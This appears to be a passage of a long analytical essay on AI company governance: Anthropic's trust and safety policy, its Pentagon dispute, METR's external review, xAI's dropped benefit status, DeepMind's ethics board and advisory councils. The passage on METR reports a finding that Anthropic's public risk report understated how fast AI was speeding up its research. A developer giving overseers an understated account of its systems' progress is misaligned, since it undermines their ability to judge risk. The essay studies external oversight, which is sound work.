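### Is the trust powerless?

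*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* made the best-known case against the trust in 2024. The post said that Anthropic had not published the trust agreement or the size of the supermajority that could override it. Amazon and Google might have held enough stock to come close to that supermajority by themselves. Even if stockholders never used the power, the threat of it could keep the trustees quiet. The post also argued that the secrecy was evidence against the trust, since publishing the percentage would do Anthropic little harm unless it was embarrassing.

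The charter became public later that year and partly answered the post. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a follow-up from the same newsletter, found that the Class T stock would exist indefinitely unless the trust itself gave it up. The 85% threshold is also demanding, so the argument from secrecy was weaker than it had looked. But the follow-up concluded that most of the stockholders' power over the trust probably came from the unpublished agreement, especially the right to "enforce" it. Depending on the wording, the company could sue its own trustees to make them do their job or to intimidate them.

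The critics also complained that the trust was slow. Vox had reported that it would elect a director in the autumn of 2023, but Kreps did not join the board until May 2024. The later delay was more serious. From November 2024 the trust could elect three of Anthropic's five directors, a majority, but for some fifteen months, until at least February 2026, it had filled only two of those seats. No rule set a deadline, a careful search takes time, and the trustees may have been satisfied with the board as it was. Still, a search for one director doesn't usually take over a year, and people worried about a sudden crisis would presumably want their majority in place before it started.

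Anthropic's main reply is that the trust was always an experiment. In 2023 it said it wasn't ready to hold the design out as an example, and that it's rare "to get something like this right on the first try." On this view, someone had to be able to step in if the trustees proved incompetent or went beyond their purpose. Morley and colleagues defended the override in similar terms, adding that the required supermajority would grow as the company gained experience and its technology became more powerful.

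This is a fair defense of having some override, but it doesn't explain why the executives whom the trust's directors supervise should be the people best placed to use one. Whether Anthropic has kept to the idea of a rising threshold depends on how many employees must now agree.

Anthropic has also argued that the trust was never meant to intervene in ordinary business. It expected the trustees to focus on extreme events and long-range questions, such as whether leaders have an incentive to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks. On this view, a trust that rarely intervenes is working as intended. That could well be true, but nobody can confirm it until the trustees and the founders disagree about something important.

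After OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, clients and investors asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. He told them it couldn't, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, was less sure, and told TheWrap that she could see it happening there too. Israel's answer looks stronger now because the listing has made it harder for the trust to assemble a majority against the chief executive. Critics of the trust would agree that such a firing couldn't happen at Anthropic, and they object to the trust for that reason.

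The founders' dominance is the hardest objection to answer, and Anthropic's response appeals mostly to who the founders are. It calls the seven "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". That claim has some support, since they left OpenAI to start a company more concerned with safety. But the trust adds little while the founders are in charge and fit that description, and it can count on only three votes if they stop fitting it.

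The trust could matter more once the founders have gone. Without Class F, no single stockholder would automatically outvote everyone else, and the trustees would keep their special share. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic at that point. Five of the seven founders would first have to leave or sell down their shares, followed by another 540 days.

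## Whether Anthropic's structure has changed its commercial decisions

Anthropic has given up revenue for safety several times, but there is no public evidence that the Long-Term Benefit Trust ever forced it to. The company's executives appear to have made those choices themselves. In February 2026 they dropped Anthropic's promise to pause development, and no trustee objected publicly.

Dario Amodei defended Anthropic's record that autumn in a long reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate. Mowshowitz reprints the reply in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei's examples of costly decisions included holding back powerful models, refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled companies, and clashing with the Pentagon. He explained them by a strategy he calls the "race to the top", in which Anthropic stays among the leading developers and shows the others that careful work can succeed. Mowshowitz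 agrees that the decisions cost Anthropic a lot, but thinks it had to make several of them for other legitimate reasons.

### The Pentagon's terms

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

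The refusal cost Anthropic federal business and put much larger sums at risk. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ended, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra contractual protections. Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller* reports that two customers supplied nearly a quarter of Anthropic's 2025 revenue of almost $4.6 billion, and that many of its largest customers have no long-term contract. Losing one of those two could have cost Anthropic several hundred million dollars a year.

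Anthropic's sales grew rapidly in the end, reaching $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). But the company couldn't have known in February that this would happen, so the refusal still counts as a sacrifice.

In August, a federal district court found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic and violated its First Amendment rights. In September, a divided appeals panel in Washington upheld the supply chain risk designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Both rulings can stand because they concern parallel designations under different laws, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The appeals majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence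 its own models was a security risk. That reasoning could make similar refusals more expensive for other developers, since a company needs some influence over its models to enforce any limit on their use.

Amodei has defended the refusal as the company's own stance, and there is no public evidence that the trustees influenced it. The PBC form would have protected the directors if a stockholder had sued over the lost business. They probably didn't need that protection, because the board of an ordinary corporation could have argued that giving in would drive away staff and customers.

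OpenAI, which is also a Delaware PBC, signed a contract with the Pentagon, and Altman announced the agreement within hours of the government's break with Anthropic. He said it also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force, though OpenAI accepted the "lawful purposes" standard that Anthropic had rejected. If OpenAI's limits go beyond what the law already requires, it won much of what Anthropic wanted and kept the customer; otherwise, it accepted the deal that Anthropic turned down.

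On paper, OpenAI's directors had the stricter duty. If military use is a safety issue, the safety-only clause barred them from considering the contract's value to stockholders. It is unclear whether OpenAI treated the contract as a safety issue, or whether its Safety and Security Committee examined it. Anthropic, whose directors may always weigh money against safety, refused the Pentagon's terms while OpenAI accepted them, so legal form does little to explain the difference.

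### Holding back Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company withheld it from the public and offered it to nearly 50 partners, including Apple, Amazon and Microsoft, so they could secure their software. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that it later invited about 150 more organizations, including power, water and telecom companies. In June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, for general use, according to the South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026).

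Amodei says Anthropic already had models of this class in February. He thinks releasing them to everyone would have been "much more economically rational", and that waiting probably used up much of Anthropic's lead of several months over competitors.

Anthropic's revenue gives a rough idea of how much such a delay can cost. It was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* puts growth from the first quarter to the second at 145%, which implies second-quarter revenue of about $11.6 billion. If a general release in April would have added 10% to that, the delay cost Anthropic about $1.2 billion in revenue. The 10% is an assumption, but a plausible one, because Anthropic earns more than 80% of its revenue from models less than six months old.

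Anthropic also gained from the restriction. The company gave some of the world's largest technology companies early access to its best model and used the announcement to advertise the model's capabilities. It also had legal and financial reasons to be careful. It told investors that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed what any single insurer, and possibly the whole insurance industry, could cover. An ordinary corporation's board could have approved the same delay to protect its stockholders.

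The trustees reportedly encouraged the limited release. This is the closest the trust is publicly known to have come to influencing a major commercial decision. But their encouragement could have affected the decision only if management was undecided or wanted something else, and no launch plan or testimony showing either has become public.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is its framework of safety commitments. In the first version, published in September 2023, the company promised to pause development if its models advanced faster than its ability to keep them safe. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, removed that promise. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, Anthropic replaced it with regular risk reports, outside expert review in certain cases, and a roadmap of safety goals that it calls ambitious but nonbinding. Some safeguards became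 recommendations for the whole industry.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead." The reasoning is that if one careful company stops and the rest continue, the most advanced models will come from developers who care less about safety. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical post from Tech Trenches, accepts that logic but objects that Anthropic made the promise when it was worth about $4 billion and dropped it at $380 billion, once keeping it had become a competitive disadvantage.

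These dates don't prove that the valuation caused the change, but the promise had certainly become more expensive to keep. So much of Anthropic's revenue comes from recent models that it could lose a large part of its business to rivals if it stopped development for six months. Dropping the promise removed that risk, so the change isn't evidence of restraint, even if Kaplan's reasoning is right.

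The new reports do give outsiders more information. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the February report's section on the danger of AI automating AI research. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR criticized Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it, and expected the company to revise the public report.

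The August report also included some embarrassing disclosures. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes an eleven-month gap in a classifier, the software that screens requests for dangerous content, and an increase in Anthropic's estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The gap affected the company's assessment of chemical and biological risks, an area where Amodei has stressed how much Anthropic sacrifices for strict safeguards. Disclosing the gap counts in favor of the new system. But a report can only inform people about a danger, while the old promise, if Anthropic had kept it, would have stopped work on the model.

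Calvin also criticized Anthropic for writing a second, weaker document, the "frontier compliance framework", which he says contains no binding commitments about models that only employees use. Amodei defended both this document and the new RSP as necessary for flexibility. OpenAI has a similar pair of documents, and at both companies the weaker one leaves out much of what might happen before a model is released to the public.

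The trustees have a limited role in these decisions. Under version 2 of the RSP, from 2024, the board approved changes after consulting the trust. Trustees can also request outside review of a risk report, approve the choice of reviewer and receive regular safety briefings. These powers help them stay informed, but consultation doesn't let them block a change. Christiano, their AI safety specialist, had left before the pause was removed, and there is no public record of what the trustees advised about it. They may have supported removing it, perhaps for Kaplan's reasons, or the board may have overridden their objections.

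### The threshold for accelerated research

The RSP also has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, whether Anthropic observes the speed-up or only expects it. In August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it didn't yet believe AI had doubled the pace, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). It kept its rating of the risk at "low".

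METR then spent about 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing employees. On 5 November it reported that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training. After comparing the August risk report with a private version and other unpublished data, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

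The figures don't directly contradict each other. METR's 1.9 compares the growth of benchmark scores in two periods, while Anthropic's estimate compared the speed of its research with what it would be without AI. METR's data also ran into the autumn. The charge of understatement therefore depends on how METR interpreted the private evidence, much of which Anthropic redacted.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but because both favor redaction, outsiders can't tell whether safety alone would have justified it.

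Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's Ajeya Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Five days after METR's report, Anthropic said in an amended stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

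Anthropic made this disclosure in the same filing that set a price range for its shares. It planned to raise up to $90.4 billion from the public offering and a private sale to partners, including money that would go to existing shareholders. Admitting that its technology was advancing faster than it had reported could have put off some investors, though it might have led others to buy more. Anthropic also had a strong legal reason to be frank, because companies that mislead investors in a prospectus can be sued. Staying silent would have been risky with METR's findings already public.

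Meeting the threshold has not visibly slowed the company. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, the day before the filing, and listed its shares on 19 November. Version 3.0 of the RSP no longer required it to stop. McCandlish promised new safety and security measures, which could cost the company money if they delay a model or take computing power away from products.

Anthropic deserves some credit for inviting METR in shortly before the listing and letting it publish an unflattering conclusion. McCandlish says the company itself started that process earlier in the year. No one has publicly credited the trustees with the review or the statement about the threshold.

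### What Anthropic told investors about profit and safety

Anthropic gave investors one clear example of a product it had passed up. According to The Straits Times, it chose not to develop image and video generators, which it called "commercially attractive", so that it could use its computing power for research and safety. This probably cost it revenue. But research includes making Claude better at the work customers already pay for, so a company interested only in profit might have made the same choice.

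The filing is less specific about future sacrifices. Anthropic warned that its precautions might hold back its models while less careful rivals moved ahead, Yeni Şafak reported. It called safety work resource-intensive, with an uncertain return, but said it expected the market to reward safe and reliable systems. If the market does reward them, safety is partly a commercial investment and needs little protection from stockholders. Mowshowitz thought the company was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety to look as normal as possible to investors.

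On 12 September, Amodei wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." Ten days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. The company said his call was mainly about future models that could fully automate AI research, for which today's safeguards would be inadequate.

Mowshowitz reads the filing as committing Anthropic to admit outside evaluators, but saying that the rest of the slowdown has to apply across the industry. Kaplan made the same argument about the pause. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call, so an agreement is possible. Until there is one, Anthropic gives up nothing under the pledge, and any one of its main competitors can prolong that situation by continuing at its current pace.

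Mowshowitz also reports that Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. This is the kind of progress Amodei most wants to slow. Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing. About $70.7 billion of that falls due in the year to September 2027. The quarterly average, $17.7 billion, is more than the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. If the board delayed a new model by three months, Anthropic would have to find about that much money while the model earned nothing.

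### Which explanation fits

Legal caution can explain the Mythos restriction and the statement about the threshold, but it is a poor explanation for the dispute with the Pentagon. A cautious lawyer is unlikely to have recommended fighting the federal government over uses that were lawful by the Pentagon's own terms.

In February 2026 Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms at considerable risk and also dropped its most demanding safety promise. It had the same legal form, trust and chief executive for both decisions, so the governance structure can't account for the difference between them. The trust's appointees also did not yet hold a majority of the board. As late as October they were only three of the six sitting directors, and the chief executive could break a tie, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026).

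OpenAI, which has a controlling charity and no Long-Term Benefit Trust, also withheld GPT-6.1 Astra and limited GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities. Two companies with different oversight bodies both held back powerful models, which suggests they were responding to similar dangers and commercial pressures.

The founders' convictions fit the whole record better. Amodei believes that Anthropic can influence other developers only while it is near the front. Someone who believes that would give up a customer, a product or a few months' lead, but would resist a promise that might take the company out of the race. The structure may still have helped, since it kept the founders in charge and gave investors advance notice that profit might suffer. Without a case of an investor trying and failing to stop one of these decisions, it's hard to know how much that protection mattered.

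It is hard to tell whether Anthropic makes a choice to protect its reputation or because its founders believe in it, since customers and employees admire many of the same choices. The company also depends on employees who could easily work elsewhere. Amodei called for a slowdown four days after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon.

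The best evidence that Anthropic acts from conviction is its less celebrated decision to keep its filters against biological weapons strict, even though they also block a good deal of legitimate science. By Amodei's account, biologists joke about how restrictive the filters are and competitors use them as a selling point. Anthropic spent months trying to reduce the false alarms, but its strictness still annoyed the biomedical research customers it most wanted. A company concerned mainly with its reputation among those customers would probably have loosened the filters.

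## xAI and DeepMind: a public-benefit status dropped and one refused

Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, became a benefit corporation in 2023 and gave up the status about a year later without announcing it. Musk controlled the company, so he could drop the commitment. DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, spent years asking Google for a more independent legal structure. Its founders needed Google's permission because they had sold the company, and Google ended the talks in 2021.

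### xAI's year as a benefit corporation

xAI did not start as a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of the PBC. SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), a printout from Nevada's business portal, shows that X.AI Corp. filed ordinary for-profit articles on 9 March 2023 and had no amendment on record as of 14 April. The company changed its status later in April, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Company Structure and Mandate* (2026), part of an index that grades AI companies on safety. The change became public near the end of the year, when The Information's *Musk's xAI Incorporates as Benefit Corporation With 'Positive Impact' Goal* reported it based on a filing from late November.

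xAI's stated purpose was to "create a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole", as quoted in Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Jumps on the Bandwagon of Rich Startups*. That is almost word for word the definition of "general public benefit" in the Nevada Legislature's *Chapter 78B* (2026), and the statute gives that purpose to every benefit corporation. If xAI's articles went no further, it promised only what the law already required of any company with the status.

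The Future of Life Institute's *Company Structure Mandate* (2025), an earlier edition of the same document, gave the purpose as advancing scientific discovery and understanding of the universe. The later edition replaced this with the statutory wording. Neither wording mentions AI safety. The benefits that Anthropic and OpenAI name are also vague, but they do concern AI.

Nevada requires a benefit corporation to report to its shareholders within 120 days of the end of each fiscal year and to post the report on its website. The report must assess the company against a standard written by an independent body. The statute lets the company make the assessment itself and requires no audit, although The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* says an outsider has to make it.

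xAI delivered no annual reports, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which draws on reporting by CNBC. If xAI's fiscal year followed the calendar, its first report came due at the end of April 2024, and it dropped the status in May. It may therefore have missed only one report, but that would have been the only one it ever owed.

### Nevada's rules and Delaware's

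| | Nevada benefit corporation | Delaware PBC |
|---|---|---|
| Directors' duty | Consider seven listed interests and factors | Balance three interests |
| Report | Every year, posted online, using an independent standard | Every two years, to stockholders, using the board's own standards |
| Vote needed to leave | Two-thirds of every class of shares | A majority of the voting stock, unless the charter requires more |
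| Who can sue over the public benefit | The company, any director, holders of 2% of a class, holders of 5% of a parent company, anyone named in the articles or bylaws | Holders of 2% of the shares, or of $2 million in shares if the company is listed |

Nevada's law is stricter than Delaware's about reporting and much stricter about ending public-benefit status. Every class of shares votes separately on ending the status, including shares that normally carry no vote, so any one class can block it. If Anthropic had incorporated in Nevada, the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have vetoed an attempt to drop the company's public benefit, because it holds the only Class T share. Delaware's statute doesn't give the trust that veto.

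The duty itself is no stronger in Nevada than in Delaware. Directors must consider employees, customers, the community and the environment, among other things, but don't have to put any of these first unless the company has committed to prioritizing a specific benefit. A board that considered the three-month delay in the earlier example and then released the model on schedule would be about as safe legally in either state.

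Nevada's statute lists who may sue a benefit corporation for straying from its mission. The attorney general isn't on the list, though the Future of Life Institute wrote in 2025 that the attorney general could sue, which would have been a big difference from Delaware. Nearly everyone on the list has a stake in the company or a seat on its board. A company can add an outsider, such as a safety organization, by naming it in the articles or bylaws, but there is no sign that xAI did. A successful plaintiff can't collect damages from the company for failing to create a public benefit, and can recover legal costs only if the court finds the failure unjustified.

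### How xAI gave up the status

xAI ended its benefit status in May 2024 by amending its charter again. Musk couldn't have done this with a bare majority of the votes, because the law required two-thirds of every class. No count of the vote is public. In late 2023 xAI had disclosed plans to raise at least $1 billion, and investors in a private company usually get their own class of preferred shares. If xAI's investors did, two-thirds of that class had to agree.

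xAI's shareholders had little reason to oppose dropping its public-benefit status, since the status mainly gave directors permission to spend money on other people. A supermajority rule like Nevada's protects shareholders from one another. It doesn't protect the public when all the shareholders want the same thing, unless someone with a different interest holds a class of shares.

The change went largely unnoticed for 15 months. According to the Future of Life Institute, citing the legal advocacy group LASST, xAI called itself a Nevada benefit corporation in Musk's suit against OpenAI from November 2024 to May 2025. OpenAI (2025) made the same mistake in its counterclaims in April 2025. Even after xAI had dropped its benefit status, JD Supra's legal commentary *From Algorithms to Altruism* discussed whether investors had overlooked the risks of that status.

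CNBC was the first to report, in August 2025, that xAI had dropped its public-benefit status, and wrote that Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, seemed not to have known. That month, xAI's *Complaint* (2025) in a trade-secrets case called the company "a Nevada corporation", which would have been true with or without the status. Carelessness is a more likely explanation than deceit, because OpenAI's lawyers could have found the amendment in the state's public records. But if Toberoff could miss the change, the status probably hadn't had much influence on xAI's decisions.

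### The mergers with X and SpaceX

xAI bought X, the social network formerly called Twitter, in March 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes both deals as transactions between companies under common control. The second valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion. According to TaxProf Blog's *What the xAI Acquisition Means for a SpaceX IPO* (2026), the companies did not consult all their investors and no investment bank gave an opinion on whether the price was fair.

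xAI apparently survived that merger as a subsidiary, so it could have kept its benefit status if it had still had one. But SpaceX, as the only shareholder, could have ended it at any time. The people entitled to sue would have been SpaceX itself, xAI's directors, and anyone who owned at least 5% of SpaceX.

In May 2026 Musk wrote that xAI would be "dissolved as a separate company" (Mint, *Elon Musk is dissolving his AI company. What that means*). The business took the name SpaceXAI in July (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*). SpaceX, a Texas corporation, told investors that Musk would be able to control the election of its whole board after the listing, partly through shares that carry ten votes each.

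SpaceXAI no longer appears to have any legal commitment to a public benefit. Piedmont Exedra reported that Musk, at the trial of his case against OpenAI, agreed that xAI was a for-profit business, but that would also have been true while it was a benefit corporation. SpaceXAI still has to obey the laws that apply to any company. It has also made voluntary statements, such as its support for Dario Amodei's call to slow AI development, but nobody can sue to make it slow down.

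### Whether xAI's conduct changed

CNBC's comparison was about pollution. A month after dropping its public-benefit status, xAI began using dozens of gas turbines to power its data center in Memphis. xAI and its supplier had promised pollution controls, but these had not appeared by August 2025, according to MediaPost. The NAACP and two environmental law groups have sued over turbines at a second data center, arguing that xAI lacked the necessary permits. *Trump DOJ Trying To Protect Musk From Lawsuit Over Memphis AI Data Center Pollution* (Bode, 2026) reports that the number of turbines grew from 27 to 57 after they sued. The Justice Department has sided with xAI, arguing that shutting off the power would threaten national security.

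Nevada's benefit law is more relevant to this case than to most questions about AI models, because it requires directors to consider the local environment and the communities around their facilities. But xAI's board could have considered the fumes and installed the turbines anyway. The timing is also weaker evidence than it seems, because xAI probably made the main decisions while it was still a benefit corporation. A company can't plan and supply a power plant of that size in a month. The lawsuit relies on the Clean Air Act, which applies regardless of a company's charter.

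There is even less evidence about AI safety. By February 2026, long after the status ended, xAI faced growing scrutiny from regulators because Grok had spread sexualized images, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026). xAI began offering Grok to users only in November 2023, so the comparison period under the status is about six months, when the company was young and the model was an early one. xAI's board is not publicly known to have cited the public benefit as a reason for any decision. The status most likely made no difference while it lasted, though the missing reports might have shown otherwise.

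### DeepMind's ethics board

In the year before Google bought DeepMind, DeepMind's founders and Google signed an "Ethics and Safety Review Agreement" on who would control the company's technology, according to 9to5Google's summary of an article in The Economist's magazine 1843. The agreement reportedly prevented Google from taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property unilaterally, and put any AGI that DeepMind built under the sole control of an ethics board. These details come from one unnamed person familiar with the deal.

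The promise of a board seems to have mattered to the sellers. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, said it was a strong reason for choosing Google, according to an article published by the Oxford Martin School. But DeepMind declined to say who was on the board, though its three founders were rumored to be members. No minutes or decisions have become public, so outsiders can't tell how often the board met or what it did. This secrecy was avoidable, since Lucid.AI, a much smaller company, had named all six members of its own ethics board.

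In 2016 an interviewer asked Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder, what gave Google the right to choose the board's members without oversight. He replied that he had said exactly the same thing to Google's co-founder Larry Page, Nature World News (2016) reported. Suleyman also said the board would concentrate on fully general learning systems and that the risks it was meant to address were decades away. On that description, the board had little to do with the products Google was already making from DeepMind's research. OpenAI and Microsoft's AGI panel later had a similar weakness.

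The agreement would also have been hard to enforce. Once Google owned DeepMind, it controlled both parties to the contract, and a subsidiary rarely sues the parent that chooses its directors. The founders might have been able to sue if they had signed personally, but it isn't known whether they did. OpenAI's restructuring agreement, by contrast, includes an outside party, California's attorney general.

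### Google's refusal

DeepMind's leaders later sought legal independence. Their proposals included a partial spinout and a legal structure of the kind nonprofit groups use, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021). Google's parent company, Alphabet, called off the talks in April 2021. The Advanced Technology Review Council, a board made up mostly of senior Google executives, became responsible for overseeing DeepMind's work. A DeepMind spokesperson told The Verge that the laboratory had explored different structures over the years and still had "operational autonomy and Alphabet's full support".

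A PBC wholly owned by Alphabet would have given DeepMind very little protection, because Alphabet, as the only stockholder, could have declined to enforce the balancing duty or voted to drop the status. The nonprofit proposal was more ambitious but much harder for Google to accept, since Google had paid for the laboratory and would presumably have had to keep funding research it no longer controlled.

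DeepMind's leaders had little to bargain with by then. Before the sale they could refuse to sell, but afterwards their main threat was to resign. When OpenAI's staff made that threat in 2023, they could go to Microsoft. Researchers who left DeepMind would have had to leave its code and models behind and find someone else to pay for computing on Google's scale. Suleyman left at the end of 2019, but for a policy job at Google. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, which made a separation even harder.

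Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, runs the merged laboratory, so he may have more influence over Google's AI than he would have had at an independent nonprofit. However, he would lose that influence if Alphabet replaced him.

When Musk adopted the benefit status for xAI in 2023, he could have issued a separate class of stock to an independent trust, which under Nevada's rules could then have vetoed the amendment of May 2024. He would have given up almost nothing by doing so at that time. DeepMind's founders wanted outside oversight enough to negotiate for years, but they should have insisted on a structure that Google couldn't cancel before they agreed to the sale, when Google still needed their signatures.

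Google's military work gives some idea of what DeepMind lost. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a 2026 commentary on LessWrong, recounts how Alex Turner resigned after trying to stop Google from letting the Pentagon use its models for essentially any purpose, including autonomous weapons. The post argues that Hassabis had sold DeepMind on the condition that something like this would not happen. An independent DeepMind could have turned the Pentagon down, as Anthropic did, but it might also have signed, as OpenAI did while a charity controlled its board.

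## Advisory councils and embedded assessors

DeepMind's founders wanted an outside body that could overrule Google. Companies more often appoint experts who can only advise them, or let evaluators inspect their models and publish some of what they find. Neither group has a vote. OpenAI has used both, and in early 2026 its mental health advisers unanimously opposed one of its products.

### OpenAI's advisers and the plan for erotica

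OpenAI announced its mental health panel in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025). The council advises on what healthy use of ChatGPT and the video app Sora should look like at any age. The six members OpenAI lists include specialists in children's use of media, human-computer interaction, and digital treatments for depression and anxiety, as well as a former pediatrician who ran a large health foundation. Some had already helped OpenAI decide which parental controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager might be in distress. OpenAI keeps the final say, writing in the announcement, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make".

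That same month, Altman said OpenAI would let adults use ChatGPT for erotica because it wanted to "treat adult users like adults". The company planned to release this "adult mode" at the start of 2026, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*.

OpenAI briefed the council on the plan in January, and every member objected, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. They argued that AI erotica could make users emotionally dependent on the chatbot, and that minors would get around the age checks. One member warned of a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI's age-detection system was making errors at the time, which supported the concern about minors.

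OpenAI kept working on adult mode. A spokesperson told the Journal that the feature would produce text but no explicit images, audio or video, and called the result smut rather than pornography. That limit does little to prevent dependency, since people can become attached to a chatbot through text alone. In late March the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had put the feature on hold indefinitely, after some employees and investors also raised concerns.

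The council got what it wanted, at least for a while, but probably not through its own efforts. OpenAI heard the council's unanimous objection in January and was still defending the product two months later. By the time OpenAI gave way, the objection was public, and people whose money and work the company needed were also uneasy.

### Google's council and Axon's board

Advisers who think a company is ignoring them can resign publicly. Two earlier panels give some idea of what that achieves.

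In March 2019 Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight people, who were to meet four times that year. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigrants. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, stepped down. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it. The employees' opposition helped end the council before it had met, so nobody can say whether Google would have followed its advice.

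Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, is a useful case because its AI ethics board had worked with the company for years. In 2019 Axon followed the board's advice not to put facial recognition on its body cameras. In spring 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against even a small police trial of drones armed with Tasers. That June, about a week after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would develop such drones to stop school shootings. The plan went well beyond the trial the board had just rejected.

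Nine members, a majority of the board, resigned. Smith paused the project within days of announcing it, and his statement acknowledged that some of the advisers were leaving. The threat of a public walkout seems to have brought about the pause when the vote had not, though many other people were also criticizing the idea. Axon also gave up fairly little by pausing, because it had a concept and not a product.

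By resigning, the nine also gave up any say in what Axon did next. The company set up a new advisory council, and by December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, were testing Axon cameras with the facial recognition that the old board had advised against. Advisers who resign can draw attention to a decision while the public is interested, but the company can return to the idea years later, when those advisers can no longer resign in protest.

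### The promise of employee-like access

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator with continuing access inside an AI company and some right to publish what it finds. Outside testing began before 2026. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI described how third parties tested its models to check its safety claims. But such evaluators mostly examined the models and saw much less of how the company trained, monitored and used them.

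After the Hugging Face break-in, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would let independent evaluators in and let them publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised "employee-like access". Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

In negotiations as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports. The companies mainly worried that evaluators would pass trade secrets to rivals.

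Companies have some reason to worry about sharing secrets with evaluators, because evaluators do get hacked. METR, the nonprofit that reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models, although it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. But the evidence a company most wants to keep secret is often what an evaluator needs to judge a risk, as with the data on research speed that Anthropic redacted from METR's November report.

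### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

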